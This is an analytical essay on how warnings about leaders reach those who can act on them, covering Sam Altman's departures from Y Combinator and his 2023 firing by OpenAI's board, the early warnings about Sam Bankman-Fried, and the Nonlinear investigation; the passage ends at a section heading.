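Accounts of Altman's departure from Y Combinator conflict. Farrow and Marantz report that by 2018 several partners were so frustrated with Altman that they complained to Paul Graham, a co-founder of the firm. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, also a co-founder, then had a frank talk with Altman. According to this account, Graham later told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting, and told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him or that he resisted leaving.

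Graham denies that Y Combinator removed Altman because partners distrusted him. In statements from 2024 and 2026 that Daring Fireball reprints, Graham says Altman was running both Y Combinator and OpenAI when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive. Graham says Livingston told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, somebody else should run Y Combinator, and Altman agreed. Graham says they would have been just as happy if Altman had chosen Y Combinator. Graham also remembers a narrower remark about lying. A partner had said that he and others were unhappy, and Graham replied that Altman had reported the opposite, so Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us".

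thezvi argues that Graham's denial doesn't contradict what *The New Yorker* reported. That is true of much of it, since Graham accepts that some partners were unhappy and that Livingston raised the question of Altman's leaving. But the two versions differ on why Altman left, which is what mattered to OpenAI's directors. A man who leaves one of two jobs because he can't do both has not shown that he mistreats his colleagues.

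The memo also described Altman creating chaos and setting people against each other, which neither Graham's statements nor the *New Yorker* passage reprinted alongside them mentions. These details may be accurate, but they are what made the Y Combinator episode resemble the complaints at OpenAI, and a story could easily acquire them as it passes among people who already hold those complaints.

Like Altman, his successor told the founders that the partners were happy and was wrong. Graham says the founders now know to ask the partners directly.

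*Altman's knack for dodging bullets* (Seetharaman, 2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in Mint, reported that Altman had lost the confidence of several top leaders at each of the three organizations he had run. At his first company, the location-sharing social network Loopt, the article said that senior employees went directly to the board twice to ask it to fire him. They complained that the company was in chaos while he worked on side projects, but the board kept him.

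*The Optimist*, Publishers Weekly's review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, instead attributes his near-dismissal to allegations that he helped former colleagues illegally reverse-engineer a competitor's code in 2009. The employees may have had more than one grievance, or the accounts may conflict. Either way, Loopt's directors heard from people who worked under Altman and could question them. OpenAI's directors could question Sutskever about Y Combinator, but he knew only what Murati had told him. Anyone counting Loopt, Y Combinator and OpenAI as three separate warnings should also first check whether people at OpenAI had shaped the Y Combinator story.

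### Keeping quiet about FTX

Before FTX collapsed in November 2022, Habryka had concerns about the exchange but chose not to share them more widely, which he calls "one of the worst mistakes of my career". He says the obstacles to sharing an accusation intimidated him. People ask the critic to wait a week, gather more evidence or show the accused a draft. Each request sounds reasonable, but together they make speaking up so hard that most people give up.

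Talking to the accused stopped some of the other warnings. Habryka remembers hearing from several people who had meant to warn others about Bankman-Fried but spoke to him first. Some found him charming and others left feeling naive for having worried, although he hadn't really answered their concerns. Giving the accused a chance to reply is normally a basic part of fairness, but it works badly when a nervous individual has to do it alone, in private, with somebody far more powerful and persuasive.

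This mistake is easier to see after a fraud than before one. Someone who kept quiet about an honest founder would have no reason to write about it later, so published regrets about silence come almost entirely from cases in which the suspicion was right. It is also unclear whether wider circulation would have changed the outcome at FTX, since other people's warnings about Bankman-Fried did reach senior figures and funders in the movement. But because Habryka kept quiet, people deciding whether to take FTX's money, or to build a career on it, had less information.

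### Publishing the rumors about Nonlinear

The lesson Lightcone's staff drew from FTX affected how they handled the next set of rumors, which concerned Nonlinear, a small organization that incubated projects in effective altruism. Two former employees, who used the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, had travelled and mostly lived with its founders. From mid-2022 they told many people how miserable they had been there. In November someone anonymously posted vague rumors, and some organizations began to keep their distance from Nonlinear.

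Ben Pace, who managed Lightcone's offices, heard the rumors in early 2023, when two of Nonlinear's founders applied to visit. Their explanations did not satisfy him, and he spent about 320 hours over six months looking for negative information about Nonlinear. Less than a week before he planned to publish, Pace told the founders what he was doing. In a three-hour call, they said his list of concerns contained exaggerations and fabrications and asked for a week to collect their evidence. Pace and Habryka refused, and the founders threatened to sue.

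Spencer Greenberg, a respected member of the community who had seen a draft, also warned Pace that it contained falsehoods. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent message records that disputed another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post. Pace published it on September 7, 2023, with a notice at the top that it came from a search for negative information. He then paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each.

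Nonlinear's full reply came in December and disputed most of the claims. TracingWoodgrains, a writer with no ties to either organization, compared it with Pace's account and found errors that Pace could have avoided. Pace had reported a verbal agreement that Chloe's pay would be worth about $75,000 a year, but Nonlinear produced a written contract for $1,000 a month plus living expenses. Pace had written that nobody in the house would go out to get vegan food for Alice when she was ill, but the founders had fetched some. He had also reported that one founder asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border. TracingWoodgrains argued that this would make readers think of drug cartels, when the request was for ADHD medicine from a pharmacy. Habryka believes there was more to it.

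TracingWoodgrains objected mainly to the investigation's method. Only five people had been present for most of the important events. Lightcone's staff spent a combined total of roughly a thousand hours on the investigation, but gave three of those five people a single three-hour call after setting the publication date.

Habryka defended the refusal to wait. He thought that Alice and Chloe had reason to fear legal threats or attempts to get them fired, and that sources under attack can get help more easily once a conflict is public. He saw the threat to sue as an attempt at intimidation. He estimated that waiting another week would have meant losing about 40 hours of productive work. Rumors were already hurting Nonlinear, and he argued that clear accusations would at least give it something to answer.

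The argument about time is weak, because 40 hours is only about 4 percent of what Lightcone had already spent. The danger to the sources was a better reason not to wait, though much of that danger began when Pace told the founders about the post, and another week would have prolonged it. Habryka was right that a published claim is easier to answer than a rumor, since Nonlinear could answer specific statements with contracts and messages. But its full answer came three months after the accusations, when much of the community had already accepted them. A week's delay would have let readers see at least some of that evidence alongside the accusations.

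The corrections show that a long investigation can repeat a whisper network's main fault if almost all its information comes from one side. They don't show that Nonlinear treated Alice and Chloe well, and TracingWoodgrains thought trouble was predictable when young employees lived and travelled with their bosses.

### Giving rumors a recipient

Before any of this became public, Alice and Chloe had taken their complaints to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that organizes conferences for the movement. CEA has a community health team, which receives concerns about people and organizations in effective altruism. The movement's members work for many different employers, and some of their worst disputes arise in shared houses or at social events, so the team gives them somewhere to take concerns that no single employer would handle.

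Alice and Chloe wanted CEA to act against Nonlinear, but asked it not to tell Nonlinear about their complaints. CEA discussed a public post with them, which they were unwilling to write. CEA could not ask Nonlinear for its side without breaking their confidence, but if it did nothing, it would be ignoring two people who might be telling the truth and whose successors might suffer in the same way. It chose the mild penalty of not inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. This limited the harm to Nonlinear if the complaints were false, though it still penalized Nonlinear without giving it a chance to respond.

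A week after his post, Pace concluded that the community health team was doing too little to police the movement. The team can also be criticized for the opposite, because it supported Pace's post months before Nonlinear published its full response. Both criticisms can be fair, since the team acted cautiously while the claims were private and it could not test them, then backed them publicly when they were still largely untested.

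The team's position inside CEA also limits which warnings it can handle well. A team like this can probably deal fairly with a complaint about a conference guest, but it is much less well placed to receive a warning about a major donor, whose money may support its own employer or the organizations it works with every day. After FTX collapsed, Habryka accused CEA and similar organizations of guarding information to protect themselves. He accepted that they faced legal risks, but said these fell mostly on the organizations and their leaders, and that the movement as a whole would gain from openness.

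For ordinary complaints, a team can ask the accuser to choose one or two claims that it may put to the accused without revealing their source. This can work well at a company with hundreds of staff, because many people might have seen the same thing. It would hardly have worked at Nonlinear, where the founders could have identified the source of almost any specific claim about life in the house.

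## Warnings that go through funders and investors

A funder doesn't have to give anyone a grant, so it can act on a warning it could never prove. A grantmaker who hears from two former employees that a charity's director hides bad results can decline the next application, and the director may never learn why. The same freedom lets a funder ignore a good warning without anyone outside noticing.

Funders hear warnings in the course of ordinary work. Before making a grant, they phone people who have worked with the applicant, and they may learn most from someone the applicant didn't suggest. Afterwards they read progress reports and talk to staff. Grantmakers in the same field also share information with each other. A funder with a seat on the board sees internal papers and can question executives. Investors check a company's accounts, contracts and people before they buy a share of it (due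 diligence).

Once warned, a funder can refuse or withdraw money, or attach conditions to it, such as an outside audit or an independent director. It can also pass the warning to other funders or press for a leader's removal. Investors sometimes support the leader instead, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when they pressed for Sam Altman's return.

The best-documented warnings to funders in AI safety were about Sam Bankman-Fried. People who had worked with him warned funders more than four years before FTX collapsed.

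### The revolt at Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in the fall of 2017 to earn money for effective altruist causes. According to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022), crypto investors outside the movement didn't take them seriously, so most of the capital came from two wealthy donors inside it. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether. The loans carried 43 percent interest.

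Alameda soon lost money through carelessness as well as bad bets. According to Semafor's *Alameda Research lost money in its early days*, it misplaced $10 million worth of coins because it had no system for noticing missing transfers, and the coins had lost at least $3 million in value by the time it recovered them. The firm also mixed its trading capital with its operating cash. Staff "ended up not really knowing how much money we even had", the software engineer Naia Bouscal said in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which appears in Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns*.

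The lenders acted first, on March 22, 2018, when Ding visited Alameda's office and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans. Tallinn later told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement, and that he called in the money mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. If that is right, Tallinn, the firm's largest lender, withdrew without learning what Alameda's staff were saying.

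In early April, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried, offered to buy him out, and threatened to quit if he refused. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes a document they prepared for the meeting, in which they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. Bankman-Fried refused the next day. All four resigned, along with roughly half of Alameda's 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian, had to leave the United States because her visa depended on the job.

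Bankman-Fried told the *Journal* that the staff had left because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity, and that Alameda had dealt with the problems they raised. Alameda's assets fell to about $30 million that spring as investors withdrew. He rebuilt the firm with a few close allies and started FTX in 2019.

### What the movement's leaders heard

In the weeks around the confrontation and the months after it, Mac Aulay and others warned three influential effective altruists, according to TIME, which cited four people with knowledge of the discussions. The three were William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA and had brought Bankman-Fried into the movement; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. TIME, which had seen some of the emails, also reported that at least three people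 had cautioned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019.

Not everyone who quit recognized the picture. West (2023), in *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, described three miserable months at Alameda but thought the article made Bankman-Fried's character look simpler than it was. The main allegations from 2018 had different amounts of support:

| Allegation | Evidence | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
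| Alameda's records were so poor that it didn't know how much money it had | Several former staff, and documents in which Bankman-Fried admitted that nobody had made sure the accounts were right | He wrote that Alameda fixed the problems in March 2018 |
| He lied, and kept bad results from investors | The executives' planning document | It is unclear whether MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky saw it |
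| He agreed to share ownership, then registered himself as sole owner | A document and two people | West believes the story is more complicated, and says Alameda paid him fairly for his own informal stake |
| He had inappropriate relationships with subordinates | Three former employees | He declined to answer TIME's questions |

Nobody warned that Bankman-Fried would steal customers' deposits. FTX didn't exist when the staff quit, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. The people who spoke up told TIME that they had not reported any specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of FTX. They didn't go to regulators. At the time Alameda invested only for a few wealthy backers, so small investors had nothing at risk.

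The warnings did reach people with some power over Bankman-Fried, who sat on the board of CEA's US arm. According to one person quoted in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022), CEA's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. In an email that TIME saw, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. MacAskill has since said that Bankman-Fried was getting busier and that CEA was reforming its board.

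Karnofsky has said that he doesn't remember Mac Aulay contacting him and found no sign of it in his email, though he can't rule it out. He did hear in 2018 that Bankman-Fried had left people confused or misled, and he made some effort to find out more. He didn't think his concerns justified a public attack.

The most serious charge against MacAskill, that he threatened Mac Aulay, is also the least certain. Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay during a phone call with him in late 2018, told TIME that he "basically threatened" her. Bouscal's account is secondhand if she couldn't hear his side of the call. MacAskill later said that he remembered a heated conversation about a different matter, and that when he asked the other person, they didn't think he had meant to intimidate them. Some readers doubted that the conversation was unrelated to Alameda.

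### Where the money went

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire and one of the largest backers of AI safety. His Future Fund, which Beckstead led and MacAskill advised without pay, gave effective altruist causes more than $160 million in under nine months. About $33 million of that went to organizations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute, a research center.

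The AI money overlaps with these sums, so the totals shouldn't be added together. FTX and its associates gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to a *New York Times* count reported in *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI*. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic. The rest was much smaller but mattered a great deal to the recipients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, received $6.5 million, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*.

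FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned the same day. Fortune (2022) reported that the team wrote that it had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business and didn't expect the fund to honor most of its grants. Charities that had hired staff or started projects based on promised grants lost that money. Some that had already received grants faced demands to return them, and FTX's new managers looked into recovering the Center for AI Safety's grant.

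The Anthropic shares, by contrast, became much more valuable. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, FTX's managers expected the proceeds to help them repay customers in full. That was lucky for the customers but is irrelevant to whether anyone should have trusted Bankman-Fried with their deposits.

### An ordinary quarrel?

MacAskill declined to answer TIME's questions while Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organization, was holding an inquiry. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) later explained why the warnings hadn't stopped him from advising the fund. He remembered former staff describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down, and expecting Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX instead made a fortune and famous investors put money in, MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried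 had matured.

Some of the critics had apparently reached the same conclusion. The investor most involved in the 2018 dispute had kept some money in Alameda and told MacAskill there was no need to remove Bankman-Fried from CEA's board. By 2022, former Alameda staff and investors with old grievances were advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants or keeping much of their wealth on FTX. After the collapse, one of the people most hostile to Bankman-Fried wrote to MacAskill that it had been reasonable to see the split as a typical falling-out between founders. MacAskill showed his account to several people who had quit or reduced their investments, and they called it accurate.

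This is good evidence that hardly anyone foresaw the theft, since people who expected an exchange to lose their savings would not have left them there. The advisory roles and grants are weaker evidence because, as one reader replied to MacAskill, people who stayed close to FTX also kept their access to its money.

Alameda's success refuted the prediction that it would fail, but it didn't show that Bankman-Fried was honest, since dishonest traders can also get rich. Some of the success that reassured people also depended on customers' money. So it matters whether MacAskill heard complaints about dishonesty or only about bad management. TIME's sources say Mac Aulay specifically raised Bankman-Fried's honesty, but MacAskill doesn't include it in his list of what he heard. Both accounts could be sincere, because people may soften an accusation of dishonesty to one of recklessness when they're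 talking to a powerful friend of the accused.

Even a weak warning can be a reason to keep some distance. Suppose a charity would gain $10 million from an honest donor but suffer $40 million in damage if the donor turned out to be a fraud. It should accept the gift only if the chance of fraud is below 20 percent (10 ÷ 50). Suppose publicly vouching for the donor would bring in another $1 million but add another $40 million in damage if the donor was a fraud. The charity should vouch only if the chance of fraud is below about 2.4 percent (1 ÷ 41). These numbers are invented, and they leave out harm to customers who might trust the endorsement, which is a reason to set both limits lower.

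So after a warning that raised the chance of fraud from 1 to 5 percent, the charity could still take the money but should not praise the donor. MacAskill did praise Bankman-Fried. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible investor. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

One person in the movement, a commenter on MacAskill's post, had estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10 percent chance per year of losing customers' funds, and lowered the estimate to 5 percent in March 2022. The commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. They had also heard that FTX was spending recklessly to prop up the price of its own token. They told someone all of this and later found that the person had forgotten most of it.

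MacAskill now thinks that pooling such opinions might have helped a bit, but that knowing how badly FTX was governed would have helped much more. The company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. A donor's adviser could have asked about each of these without having to decide whether to believe a former employee. West also argues for checks that run by default, so that nobody has to be certain about a warning before looking into it.

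### Did the professionals miss it too?

Temasek, a Singapore investment firm, spent eight months on due diligence on FTX and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit. It then invested $275 million in FTX and its US affiliate, and lost all of it. A reader replying to West pointed out that nobody had asked the auditors to examine FTX's internal controls, so the audits were less reassuring than they looked.

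The venture capital firm Dragonfly looked at Alameda much earlier and did not invest. Alexander Pack, who was then at the firm, had planned to put in a couple of million dollars, he said in an interview for *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story.’* (Beltran, 2022). His team met Alameda's executives more than a dozen times over five or six months in 2018 and 2019. The team found chaotic spreadsheets and no auditor, and waited months for an explanation of trading errors that had cost about $15 million. Bankman-Fried also wanted Dragonfly to pay extra for a share of the new exchange that Alameda's staff were building.

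Pack asked who had lent Alameda its first money, but Bankman-Fried wouldn't tell him. Pack believed Bankman-Fried didn't want him to talk to the lenders. Bankman-Fried worried that the lenders might withdraw if they learned he was seeking venture capital, and said he would probably keep it secret from them. Pack realized that Bankman-Fried could just as easily keep secrets from him. A private conversation between Pack and the lenders might have helped them both, since Pack had seen the spreadsheets and the lenders knew people who had worked at Alameda.

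Bankman-Fried said instead that Dragonfly had been deceptive, that he had rejected its offer as too low, and that it came back months later asking to buy FTX's token. If so, Dragonfly was less alarmed at the time than Pack's account suggests. Pack thinks it unfair to put all the blame on later investors, because Bankman-Fried probably learned from Dragonfly's questions how to hide problems better.

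Dragonfly's experience shows that ordinary due diligence could turn up reasons to stay away, at least in 2018. Later investors failed to find the fraud, but that only partly excuses the movement's leaders, who had talked with people who had worked under Bankman-Fried and quit. Those investors may not have had such conversations. Still, the leaders' information was several years old and concerned a different business, so it couldn't have exposed the theft by itself.

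Venture investors are also poor guides for a charity. They expect most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest, so they can accept a risk of fraud that would ruin a charity's reputation. Some of the firms that backed FTX were also not entirely independent of Bankman-Fried. Clark reported in *FTX’s Bankman-Fried Quietly Invested More than $500 Million in Sequoia* that he had quietly put money into them. This doesn't prove the money changed anyone's judgment, but an outsider who took Sequoia's backing as independent confirmation didn't know about the connection.

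### When the warning is about the donor

Anyone who acts on a warning about a donor may have to give up the donor's money. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so wealthy. His wealth explains the response to warnings in 2022 better than the response in 2018. He was already an important donor to CEA in 2018, but he was not yet a billionaire and MacAskill expected his firm to fail. Friendship, and some leaders' distrust of Mac Aulay after internal disputes at CEA, probably mattered more than money then. By 2022, Beckstead's job and part of CEA's budget depended on Bankman-Fried.

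A donor's influence also discourages people from giving warnings. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement and closeness to MacAskill deterred people who wanted to work in it from speaking out. Another person, who did warn others, said Bankman-Fried told critics he could destroy them. However, Bankman-Fried let West tell job candidates why they shouldn't join, and West's severance agreement had no non-disparagement clause.

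Semafor reported that CEA announced a due diligence policy for all donors and hired an outside firm to research those who gave more than $20,000 a year. CEA did this after US prosecutors charged one donor, the cryptocurrency founder Ben Delo, over weak controls against money laundering. Such a firm would probably have found little about the 2018 complaints, which were private. CEA's leaders knew about the complaints, so the check could work only if they told the people doing it.

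Decisions about a suspect donor are best made by someone whose salary doesn't depend on them. Open Philanthropy was in a better position than most to make one, because it had its own money and no formal relationship with FTX. But Holden Karnofsky thought of the matter as "not being my responsibility", according to *Holden Karnofsky’s recent comments on FTX* (Vaintrob, 2023). He later wished he had asked whether the movement should distance itself from Bankman-Fried, regardless of who was responsible for the association. He also regretted not doing more to help identify bad actors and warn people about them.

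### When one funder's opinion decides

Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried were the two major funders in their field. Karnofsky held back because he thought that if one attacked the other without very strong evidence, people would see it as a fight over territory.

A mistaken warning from a dominant funder can do great harm. Suppose each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound research group. If they judge independently, all five will reject it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). If the other four follow the first, all five will reject it in one case out of five. The group may then close without hearing the claim behind the rejections, and its staff may struggle to find other work because most employers in the field rely on the same funders.

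A funder can also use this power to retaliate. Pack says that for roughly a year after the talks failed, Alameda and FTX's venture arm refused to invest in any company that he or Dragonfly was involved with. Bankman-Fried called this false. Such a boycott would have cost start-ups money because of a dispute they had no part in.

Funders can reduce the danger by sharing what they know and how they know it, but not their conclusions. Another funder can check a claim like "two former employees told us the accounts were a year late," but might simply copy the decision if told "we wouldn't touch them." If the source can safely allow it, the funder can also ask the applicant about the claim. If Open Philanthropy were more careful about possible bad actors, as Karnofsky wished, it would turn away more innocent people as well as more guilty ones.

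### A funder on OpenAI's board

A board seat lets a funder observe an organization directly instead of waiting for someone to report a problem. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money.

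Karnofsky also had sources that few directors have. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, shared a house with him, and he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties and the fact that both men were its technical advisers. It therefore relied partly on OpenAI's employees for advice in the field where it was judging OpenAI.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that in exchange for the seat OpenAI received money from Open Philanthropy but mainly gained a respected funder's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. After such a public commitment, a funder has some reason to hope that later warnings are wrong.

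Karnofsky made his most important known objection when OpenAI created its "capped-profit" company, which would limit investors' returns and belong to the nonprofit. He argued that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and said, "I can't do that in good faith." Notes from the time show that he voted against it, according to a *New Yorker* passage that thezvi quotes. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The minutes then recorded Karnofsky's vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent.

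OpenAI disputes this. It told the magazine that several employees recall Karnofsky abstaining, and it provided the minutes. The minutes can't settle the matter because their accuracy is in dispute. The employees' memories are stronger evidence, but they are of a meeting several years earlier, while the notes were written at the time. If the notes are right, the change removed a warning from the official record, and a regulator reading the minutes later would have thought Karnofsky took no position, when he had objected that the charity was getting a bad deal. A director can protect an objection by putting it in a letter to the whole board and keeping a copy.

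Karnofsky's objection didn't stop the restructuring, which shows how little a single vote can do. The seat's other effects are harder to judge because, as a commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* noted, nobody can see what the board would have done without a particular director.

### Funders since 2025

Outsiders can't easily tell whether funders have become more careful since FTX, because a funder that turns down a grant over a private warning has no reason to announce it. Karnofsky said in 2023 that he didn't expect a dramatic visible change in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*.

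The OpenAI Foundation has a paper value of roughly $130 billion, much of it in OpenAI shares. It has begun making grants, including a $40.5 million round for nonprofits working on civic engagement and workforce development. Some philanthropic leaders question its independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation's board largely overlaps with the company's, so a charity that takes its money and then hears something troubling about OpenAI's leaders will have to decide whether to warn other funders, knowing that its next grant may depend on the people it would be warning about.

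## How boards learn about a chief executive: OpenAI in 2023

A director with doubts about a chief executive has to decide whether to dismiss that person, and usually depends on the same person for the facts. Directors tend to have other jobs and to meet only a few times a year. If a director spends 100 hours a year on a company whose 700 employees each work 2,000 hours, the staff work 14,000 hours for every hour the director does. The chief executive normally chooses how much of that work the director sees.

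A chief executive can therefore mislead directors without telling them anything false, because directors can't ask about an event they have never heard of. Outside auditors give directors a second source of information on the company's finances. Directors usually have no such source on safety tests, or on how the chief executive treats colleagues, unless they arrange one or an employee comes to them.

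OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, believed that its structure would resist pressure from investors. But the structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed, and her fellow director Helen Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being informed about things." Toner's testimony appears in *Musk v. Altman*, part of the local news site Piedmont Exedra's daily coverage of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

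The directors also had few chances to hear from anyone else. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who compiled the case against Sam Altman, testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. An employee was able to tell McCauley about the release in India because McCauley happened to be in the building.

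David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the executives rather than managing the work itself. One of its most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and Schizer thought a board could not accept one who failed to give it complete and reliable information. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and that he based his opinions about OpenAI on facts they asked him to assume. His general account of a board's duties is much harder to dispute, but it puts directors in the awkward position of judging the person who supplies most of their evidence.

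### What the directors say Altman didn't tell them

Toner's best-known example comes from a podcast interview, in which she said, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. According to *The Atlantic*, some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Altman may not have expected the launch to matter much. The board's learning of it from Twitter is therefore weak evidence of concealment, though it shows how removed the directors were from the company's daily work.

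The India release is more serious because it bypassed a safety check. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Toner testified that Microsoft had released this version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, without the safety board's approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. Because Microsoft released the model, the complaint against Altman is that he didn't mention the release in his briefing. How much this omission counts against his candor depends on what he knew at the time.

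Toner also testified that OpenAI released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. This allegation goes further than the others because it concerns something Altman said. Mira Murati's sworn testimony about the legal team's supposed clearance partly supports it. Whether he lied depends on what the lawyers had told him. He could also have honestly believed that an updated version of a reviewed model needed no second review.

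Toner's last example concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. She said in the interview that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, even though he constantly presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't deny that he owned it, but says that putting the fund in his name was the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. His ownership ended by April 2024. Even if OpenAI is right that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, the directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge that for themselves.

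OpenAI considered a large contract to buy energy from Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both had a stake. The board knew about their interests, and neither man voted. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, still disliked the proposal, which she called "super out of left field" because Helion had not yet shown that it could produce power at scale. Zilis considered Altman a friend but also has four children with Musk, so her testimony about Altman calls for some caution. She was questioning Altman's judgement, and she could do so because she knew the facts.

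Toner said the directors took no action for so long because Altman could offer an innocent explanation for each incident. She and the three others who later voted to fire him eventually decided that they couldn't believe what he told them. McCauley testified to the same doubts. She also described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior, and reports that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty.

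Directors who no longer believe a chief executive's reports can't use them to oversee the company, even if they can't prove a lie. Their distrust is a reasonable ground for dismissal if they have seen for themselves that the reports left things out, but it would be a dangerous one if it came mainly from rumor.

Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events. They cited the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry after the crisis, and wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Their experience is good evidence of how he treated the new board but much weaker evidence about earlier years, since a chief executive who has just been fired over candor and then reinstated has an unusually strong reason to keep directors informed.

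### How the executives' complaints arrived

Sutskever hesitated for a long time because, he said in his October 2025 deposition, he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The usual tests of a director's independence don't measure friendship, so a director with no job at the company and no shares in it can pass them and still like its leader too much to hear a complaint fairly.

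Several directors, including Zilis, then left in quick succession. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI, and the independent directors were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. A majority of six is four, so if Altman and Brockman both opposed the dismissal, all four other directors would have to vote for it, including Sutskever, who was the main person warning the board.

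Waiting made sense for Sutskever, because an earlier complaint would probably have failed and Altman would then have known who was behind it. But the delay meant that other directors made large decisions without knowing about his concerns. In 2023 the board approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, presumably without the independent directors knowing that Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, wanted Altman removed.

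The independent directors first heard the complaints in conversation. Sutskever talked to Toner about Altman's management and then to all three directors. Someone, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots, and the directors asked him to collect them, which led to the memo. The request was sensible because written messages don't fade or change as memories do, but a reader of screenshots still has to remember that somebody chose which messages to include.

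Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included part of her written review of Altman and text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever said at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). She was therefore not a neutral witness, though that doesn't make her material false.

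Sutskever's memo about Altman was 52 pages long. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *The New Yorker*'s figure of about seventy pages probably covers the whole set. Some directors treated the documents as proof against Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

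Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. This lowered the risk to him and Murati, but made it harder for directors to reread and compare its claims, or to show later what the board had relied on. Lawyers kept copies, and the public learned the contents of the memo about Altman mainly because Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever about it two years later.

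### One main witness

Sutskever's deposition makes it possible to trace many of the memo's claims to their sources:

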